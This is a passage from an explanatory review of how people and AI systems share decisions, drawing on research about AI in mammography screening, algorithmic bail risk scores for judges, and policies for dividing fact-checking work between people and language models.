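The study estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%), while recalls stayed about the same. This comparison is less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to another program for the harder ones, partly because that program had better zoom tools. The researchers corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the rates were much closer, at 6.4 with the AI and 6.0 without it. The number of cancers found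 after an alert doesn't depend on the correction, and at 0.8 per 1,000 women, these cancers could account for most of the estimated gain.

Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, were among the paper's authors.

### When the AI is wrong

The safety net protects against radiologists' mistakes, but AI can also cause them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate, on a standard scale, how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

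| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also gave the wrong rating for about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions, so the same people relied on the AI both too much and too little. The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so we can't tell how well the radiologists would have rated these mammograms alone. A rating one step off on the scale also may not mean a missed cancer.

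AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a small experiment from the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these scans slightly less closely when using the software.

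False marks did less harm. When the AI had marked something harmless, readers were better at clearing the scan than they had been alone (39% compared with 21%). The researchers therefore want developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. But more sensitive software would probably also produce more marks, and readers spent 34 seconds on a scan with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on one with none. The test set contained far more cancers than real screening does, so a 32-point drop in sensitivity for cancers the AI missed doesn't mean overall detection would fall that much.

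PRAIM's "normal" tag could cause the same kind of mistake, because it appears before the radiologist opens the scan. Among scans with this tag, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. If the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, many fewer than the 204 they found after an alert. But these rates are based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists' choices about which scans to read with the software could also explain the gap.

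### Scans that nobody reads

If radiologists pay little attention to scans that the AI tags as normal, a screening programme might save time by not asking them to read those scans at all. PRAIM's figures show why this approach, called selective automation, is tempting. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, one radiologist would need about 1,700 hours to read them all, or 84 hours for each cancer found. The same calculation for the other scans gives a little over an hour per cancer. Radiologists also recalled about 95 women for every cancer they found among the tagged scans.

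Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the AI, close to the 17.6% gain when radiologists read every scan. Recalls would have fallen by 15%, and radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

A Spanish trial tested this approach prospectively. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies in parallel to the scans of 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans with no human reader and helped two radiologists with the rest. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the results:

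| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Change in reading workload | – | −63.6% |

For every 1,000 women, the second strategy recalled about 7 more and found 1 more cancer. Standard reading recalled 7 or 8 women for each cancer it found, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones. The results depended on the type of scan. Elías-Cabot and colleagues found that detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

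Because every scan also went through standard double reading, no woman in this trial depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safer and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same women. But the trial can't show how radiologists would work if they read only the scans that the AI had not cleared. They would see a higher share of cancers, which might keep them more alert, but trainees would see fewer normal scans to learn from. The possible loss of skill after AI-assisted colonoscopy is a reason to watch for a similar effect in radiology.

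Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that the AI could do the first reading of every scan. The review of ten years of research reports that the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). The AI could clear a woman without a human reader, but a conference of radiologists had to discuss any scan it flagged before she was recalled. It is sensible to keep people involved at this step because they have to discuss only the small share of scans that look suspicious.

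Clearing scans automatically depends on a threshold, and a threshold that works on old scans may not work in a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54% of cancers and the first human reader found 44%. When the researchers ran the AI on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the new data differed too much from the old. If nobody reads the scans an AI clears, a badly set threshold could go unnoticed until women return with cancer. A programme could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

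Britain is now testing a more cautious change, in which one radiologist would still read every scan. Its EDITH trial will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to find out whether AI can replace the second radiologist, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

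## Judges and bail risk scores

A court can't easily check its decisions to jail people before trial, because nobody sees what those people would have done if free. Researchers have found ways to estimate this, and in simulations an algorithm chose whom to release much better than judges did. But when judges received risk scores and kept the final say, their decisions usually changed only modestly, and a randomised trial found no change in crime or missed court dates.

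### The decision and the forecast

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until the case is over. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return to court, demand cash bail (a deposit the defendant must pay to get out), or order the defendant to stay in jail. If the judge demands cash bail, whether the defendant stays in jail depends on whether they can pay it.

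A risk score predicts what the defendant will do if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to release in one county and cash bail in another. The PSA is a decision-support tool because the judge may ignore the recommendation.

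### A simulation in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on data covering about 758,000 bail decisions for defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the algorithm predicted that risk.

In the simulation, using the algorithm to decide whom to jail could cut "crime" (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also achieve gains while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court.

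These calculations run into the *selective labels problem*, because outcomes are available only for the defendants judges release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approves a loan that an algorithm would refuse, the repayment record shows who was right, but if the officer refuses a loan that the algorithm would approve, there is no repayment record to check. Similarly, a court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial. Released defendants with similar files are an imperfect guide, because the judge may have jailed the defendant for a reason that isn't in the file.

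Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges to test an algorithm without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Courts in New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a stricter judge releases 80 and 15 miss court. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and count as jailed the ten that the algorithm rates as riskiest. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then have done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, with 11 defendants missing court instead of 15.

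The algorithm also did better than the judges in this comparison. But the method can only test jailing more people than a lenient judge did, not releasing people whom that judge jailed. The headline figures therefore still depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. No judge in the study saw the algorithm's predictions, so the figures describe replacing judges' decisions rather than helping judges make them.

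### Kentucky judges go back to old habits

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways," and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

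The effect on who left jail was smaller from the start, because many of the defendants who no longer had to post bail would have managed to pay it. Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Those increases would be expected if a court simply released more people, but people had hoped that risk scores would help judges avoid them by choosing better whom to release.

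Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Albright's study of Kentucky cases in which some judges' decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation and others did not, although the underlying predictions were the same. A lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges, because if a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed official advice is blamed less than one who acted alone.

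Fear of blame can also push judges to follow the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that just before facing a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

### What overrides reveal

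A judge who overrides a score may know something it doesn't, may be making a mistake, or may simply be willing to accept more or less risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated the last of these from the other two. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had received algorithmic recommendations since the mid-2000s. For each judge, they calculated

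effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate,

where misconduct means missing court or a new arrest. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A lenient judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does gets a result of zero. A positive number means the judge is worse than the score at picking out the risky ones.

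The selective labels problem also arises here, because the score would release some people whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues again relied on near-random assignment to judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 70% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 11%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line gives 13% for a rule that releases all of them. This step matters because without the random assignment, using only best-case and worst-case guesses about jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The main result was similar when the researchers extended the line in other ways.

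In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Judges see the criminal record that the score already uses, so some may have counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays.

The other 10% of judges beat the score on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that wasn't in the records. When the researchers modeled each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, the weaker judges did worse than their model. The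 better judges did better than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was useful.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that predicted misconduct. They relied more on cash bail, while the better judges more often required counselling or addiction treatment. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants, although that case had almost no bearing on the next one. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put far more on mental health, substance abuse and money.

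This is the best evidence in any of these fields that some people can improve on an algorithm by overriding it. But a court can't easily use it to decide which judges should be allowed to override. Experience and override rates don't identify the better judges, and measuring a judge's skill takes years of outcome data.

### The Dane County experiment

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and co-authors, reports what it calls the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official at a defendant's first hearing received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation in a random half of cases. The official then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

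In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The PSA can be calculated for every case, so they could measure how often the judge agreed with it even when he or she had not seen it.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
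| Judge releases, score recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge sets cash bail, score recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the score raised agreement from about 70% to 75.5%. It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, which was in about a quarter of cases in both groups.

To test whether the score improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because cases were randomly assigned, those where the judge saw the score and those where the judge didn't should contain the same share of people who would behave if released. If the judge releases two more of these people per 100 cases with the score than without it, the judge must also set cash bail for two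 fewer. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups, though not the number of errors in each.

On this measure, the score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The researchers then compared the judge with a rule that always follows the score's recommendation. No defendant in the trial faced such a rule, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its error rate. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge set cash bail but the score recommended release, because nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail. These cases were fairly rare, since the score was usually the harsher of the two.

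Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the score. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a wrong release. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if one unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrong release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better at any value tested. The team also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about how current models would do.

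The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found modest changes in decisions and no significant changes in outcomes. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it did not. With the score, 28% of all defendants were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

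Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not distinguish well between risky and safe defendants in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail also seemed to have little effect, since only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. As a rough estimate, if the score changed the decision in 6 of every 100 cases, in line with the rise in agreement, and bail affected behaviour in 5% of those, the score would change what the defendant did in about 3 cases per 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

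### Why the studies disagree

In the New York simulation, the algorithm replaced the judge and decided who went to jail, where people can't miss court by choice or commit a crime in the city. In the Dane County trial, judges received the score only as advice, and they were deciding whether to require a deposit. If requiring a deposit has little effect on outcomes, a better forecast can't improve them much.

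It is harder to explain why a risk score did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County. The two places used different scores, and the mid-Atlantic one predicted misconduct well, nearly matching more sophisticated algorithms. The comparisons also differed. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, but in Dane County following the score would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%. A rule that sets bail for more people will usually set it unnecessarily for more people, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Part of the score's poor result may therefore reflect the county's choice of threshold, which officials could change without changing how the score predicts risk.

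A newer trial in Utah shows how much the PSA's effect depends on local practice. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from four counties that used the PSA. Judges there were much harsher than the score, which recommended release without bail for about two thirds of defendants. Judges who did not see the score released 18% that way, and judges who did released 24%. The PSA therefore made Utah's judges more lenient, while in Dane County it left the overall use of cash bail unchanged. Utah's judges also decided from paper files, without a hearing, so they had less chance to learn anything outside the record.

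Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The county changed other bail policies at the same time, so the score may explain only part of these results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI and judicial decisions and concluded that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

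### Good reasons to depart from a forecast

Calling an override an error assumes that the judge's only job was to predict misconduct. *Judging facts, judging norms* questions a similar assumption in the design of these tools, that predicting a fact such as reoffending is the right way to support a moral and legal judgement about bail. Suppose a single parent charged with shoplifting has a 30% chance of missing court. A judge can accept that forecast and still think jail would be wrong, because the children would lose their carer over a minor offence.

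The forecast is also incomplete because it covers only what happens after release. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court if released without bail. A deposit would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but would not help the second, who misses appointments because of an unreliable bus. They have the same score, but bail makes sense only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would account for what happens under each possible decision and for the harm of unnecessary detention. When they applied this approach to the Utah data, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the values they put in. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often judges did better with the PSA, mainly because it had made them more lenient.

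The law limits this defence of overrides. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases the parent out of concern for the children is breaking the rules. The judges also did poorly across different types of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that they were skilfully pursuing some other goal.

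Where judges may weigh other things, they should still do so consistently. A judge who releases single parents should do so regardless of the day of the week or the defendant's race. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan point out that different judges often treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. A court can look for such differences by comparing how often judges override the risk score for defendants with the same score.

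An earlier version of Albright's study, Albright (2023), made this comparison in Kentucky. Lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can happen even if every judge treats both groups alike, in which case reviewing each judge separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose one judge follows 80% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%. If 80% of white defendants go before the first judge and 80% of Black defendants go before the second, white defendants get the recommended leniency 72% of the time and Black defendants 48%.

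Defendants with the same score can have different cases, so a gap like this needs explaining but doesn't prove discrimination. Courts could ask judges to record a reason for each override, as some hospital alert systems do, and check whether judges apply those reasons equally to everyone. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a judge who cites the score may have decided before looking at it. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from their institutions.

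## Fact-checkers and the choice of which cases to automate

Researchers can count people's mistakes in fact-checking by giving them statements with known answers, whereas a court can't learn whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used such statements to find out which ones an AI should judge alone, which ones people should judge, and whether those people should see the AI's opinion. In their results, updated in August 2026, the best policy left the cases the AI was confident about to the AI and the rest to people. Showing people the AI's opinion on the cases left to them made almost no difference.

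### The rule for automating a case

Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. An AI deciding alone answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. For example, it is right 80% of the time both at *x* = 0.8, where it answers "true", and at *x* = 0.2, where it answers "false".

Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. *V* covers everything the person does after seeing the number, such as searching the web, ignoring the AI or copying it. The AI should decide alone when

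max{*x*, 1 − *x*} > *V*(*x*),

and a person should decide otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gives only three values of *x* to 1,000 statements.

| AI's probability *x* | Statements | AI alone is right | Person who sees *x* is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 300 | 90% | 80% | AI |
| 0.55 | 300 | 55% | 65% | Person |
| 0.95 | 400 | 95% | 85% | AI |

The AI alone gets 815 statements right (270 + 165 + 380), and people who see *x* get 775 right (240 + 195 + 340). The best policy is to send only the middle group to people, which gets 845 right (270 + 195 + 380), an accuracy of 84.5%.

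A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better to go on. Their *V*(*x*) would be at least max{*x*, 1 − *x*} for every *x*, so automation would never improve accuracy. In this framework, automation improves accuracy only because people misuse the AI's advice.

### Predicting how a design will perform

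A designer can estimate *V* from past cases in which people saw *x*, if the right answers are known. It is harder to predict what people would do with a different kind of advice, such as a vaguer message. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys. Under this assumption, the wording doesn't matter, and a message covering several values of *x* has the same effect as their average. If the AI's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, a person who knows only that should do as well as one who sees "70%".

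People can be biased or lazy without breaking this assumption, as long as their biases and effort depend only on the probability they see. The assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. As an extreme case, suppose that half of a set of statements are true, and that the AI and the person can both tell which ones. If the software hides the AI's answers and shows "50%" each time, the person still gets everything right. Now suppose that both can only guess. The person again sees "50%" but is right only half of the time. The same message leads to two accuracies, so there is no single *V*(0.5).

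If the assumption holds, the designer can calculate the accuracy of any policy from *V* and the distribution of the AI's probabilities. Whether people should see the exact probability depends on the shape of *V*. Suppose people are right 66% of the time when they see either 40% or 60%, and 62% of the time when they see 50%. Replacing both numbers with their average, 50%, would lower accuracy by four percentage points. If *V* is convex, meaning it curves upward like this everywhere, exact advice is at least as good as vague advice. If precise advice made people stop searching, *V* might have a different shape, and it could be better to hide some of the detail.

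### Five policies and 2,000 people

The experiment had two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults from the online research platform Prolific judged 30 statements each. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as true or false. About 65% of them were true. Participants saw each statement with the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They then used a slider to give their own probability, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

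The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers measured how strongly it favoured "true" over "false" as its next word, then calibrated that number against the labels.

Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have got alone, but *V* shows that they didn't simply copy it. When the AI was at 50%, and could only guess, they were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

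*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses these results to design five policies, which the researchers registered in August 2024, before testing them. In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | Exact *x* | 75.1% | 74.9% |
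| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | Average for their cases (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with a three-level signal | 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with full advice | Exact *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without advice | Average for all statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

For the policies with automation, the measured figures combine people's results on their own cases with the AI's known accuracy on the others.

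The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with full advice by 2.6, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. It was therefore worth having people decide some of the statements, but when they decided all of them with full advice, they did slightly worse than the AI alone.

Hiding the advice on the remaining cases lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.44). The AI was unsure in these cases, so people learned little from its probability. *V* is almost flat in that range, so people were about equally accurate whether they saw 40% or 60%.

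Automation also saved human time. People who saw the advice on every statement spent about 45 seconds on each, or 12.4 hours per 1,000 statements. When the AI handled the statements on which its confidence was high, this fell to 5.6 hours if people saw advice on the rest, and 4.5 hours if they didn't. The policy without advice saved more time mainly because it left slightly fewer statements to people.

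Some organisations may want a person to decide every case. The AI's advice was much more useful in that setting, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Answering "true" every time would have scored about 65%, so the advice added about as much (3.4 percentage points) as people's own knowledge and searching did (about 4 points).

The three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability. It resembles the colour-coded alerts in Penda's clinics, but participants saw only percentages, so the result doesn't show that colours or phrases such as "likely false" would work as well.

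All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest miss was for people without advice, who did better than *V* predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. Algorithmic triage, the method's main competitor, assumes that advice doesn't change people's accuracy on a case. It would have predicted 61% accuracy for the statements with the "24%" signal, while *V*'s prediction and people's measured accuracy were both 73%.

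### When a yes or no works better

People sometimes decide more accurately when an AI gives them a yes-or-no signal instead of an exact probability. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse applications, with a bonus for each correct decision. Some saw the AI's exact score, while others saw only whether it was above or below 50%. Specialists with the yes-or-no signal were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than those with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI.

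Specialists are less likely to overrule the AI when its advice is vague. A specialist who sees a 60% chance of repayment may trust a bad feeling about the application and refuse the loan. If the software shows only "above 50%", the specialist can't tell this applicant from one with a 90% chance and is more likely to approve.

This helped because the specialists' own opinions added nothing to the AI's prediction, so they should never have overruled it. The AI alone would have done at least as well, and the format mattered only because a person had to decide. In the fact-checking task, people knew things that the AI didn't. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a two-level signal would also be best there for making people agree with the AI, but exact probabilities were better for getting the answers right.

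### Too much confidence in one's own search

People in the fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to the AI relative to their own evidence. The probabilities they gave suggest that they did so because they trusted themselves too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true.

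To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the kind of formula that some of them had applied to radiologists reading chest X-rays. It puts a weight *b* on the log odds from the AI and a weight *c* on the log odds from the person's own evidence. If half of all statements are true and the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The estimates were *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6, so people gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much.

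Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), while a person estimates 25% from their own search (odds of 1 to 3). Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 3, or a 57% chance, so the better answer is "true". With the estimated weights, the person arrives at about 34% and answers "false".

The researchers calculated that correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI far too little weight. This may be because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the researchers had not planned the overconfidence analysis in advance.

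Seeing the AI's probability also reduced the time people spent on each statement by about 4 seconds. The drop was 7 seconds when that probability was above 75%, but only 1 second when it was between 25% and 75%. The researchers estimate that this lower effort reduced the share of statements people's own evidence would have classified correctly by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as very likely false. Agarwal and colleagues cite a larger drop in effort in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, where more precise AI predictions reduced it by nearly 40%.

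A designer might offset overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's probabilities, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. The researchers calculated that this would produce 74.7% accuracy if people kept believing the numbers. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the true probabilities.

Teaching people to weigh the evidence better would help more where a person must decide every case than where the confident cases are automated. A statistical model that combined the participants' stated probabilities with the AI's got 75.3% of statements right, about 2 points more than the participants did with the same advice. That is only 0.4 points more than the policy that automated the confident cases, so dividing the work had already achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

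### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment but is now old. *V* describes how people respond to a given probability, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting more people. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for its probabilities on 5,000 of the statements and combined these with the *V* from the first stage.

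| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with full advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People add about 2.3 points to what GPT-4o achieves alone and about 0.4 to what Sol achieves alone (both calculated before rounding). Most of the statements that still go to people are close to the cut-offs, where a person is only slightly more accurate than the AI.

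Out of every 1,000 statements, people would judge 455 when the AI is GPT-4o and get about 23 more of them right than it would. When the AI is Sol, they would judge 139 and get about 4 more right. That is one extra correct answer for about every 20 human judgements with GPT-4o and every 35 with Sol. Whether one extra correct answer justifies 35 human judgements depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

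Giving people the final say on every case looks much worse with Sol, the better model, than with GPT-4o. In this estimate, people who see GPT-4o's advice do slightly better than GPT-4o alone, while people who see Sol's advice do 3.4 points worse than Sol alone because they overrule many more correct answers.

Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers examined 20 of its supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If the same share applies to the rest, Sol was clearly wrong on about 5% of statements (13.6% × 8/20), although 20 cases are too few for a precise figure.

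The estimate also assumes that people would treat an 80% from Sol as they treated an 80% from GPT-4o. Someone who has used better models may trust the number more, which would raise *V* for confident cases. For uncertain cases, the estimate probably overstates how well people would do. Participants could search Google while GPT-4o could not, which helps explain how they beat it when it was unsure. If Sol has already searched the web and is still unsure, a person's search is less likely to settle the question.

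### From Wikipedia claims to real fact-checking

Professional fact-checkers may search better than online volunteers and judge their own skill more accurately. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, report that fact-checking organisations are increasingly adopting generative AI to support their work. An organisation doing so would need to estimate *V* for its own staff, because the 33% and 69% cut-offs apply to amateurs. Within the experiment, though, separate cut-offs for stronger and weaker participants would have raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

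Professionals may not keep a large lead over AI either. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do", but did not report an error rate.

Real claims are often not simply true or false. The fact-checker PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 now-old language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The *V* method can handle six ratings in principle, but the AI would then give six probabilities instead of one, and the designer would need much more data to learn how people respond to every combination of probabilities.

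Whether advice helps can also depend on the number of possibilities. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more evidence to gather, at a cost. The advice can make the final decision worse on average when there are three or more possible states of the world, but never when there are only two, even if the person searches less because of it.

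In one example, a patient has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a lot for the first, helps a little for the second and is harmful for the third. Without advice, the doctor orders a test. The AI's advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the test, even though the result would have helped the patient more than the advice. Skipping the test is rational for the doctor, who saves the cost of testing, but the patient gets a worse decision.

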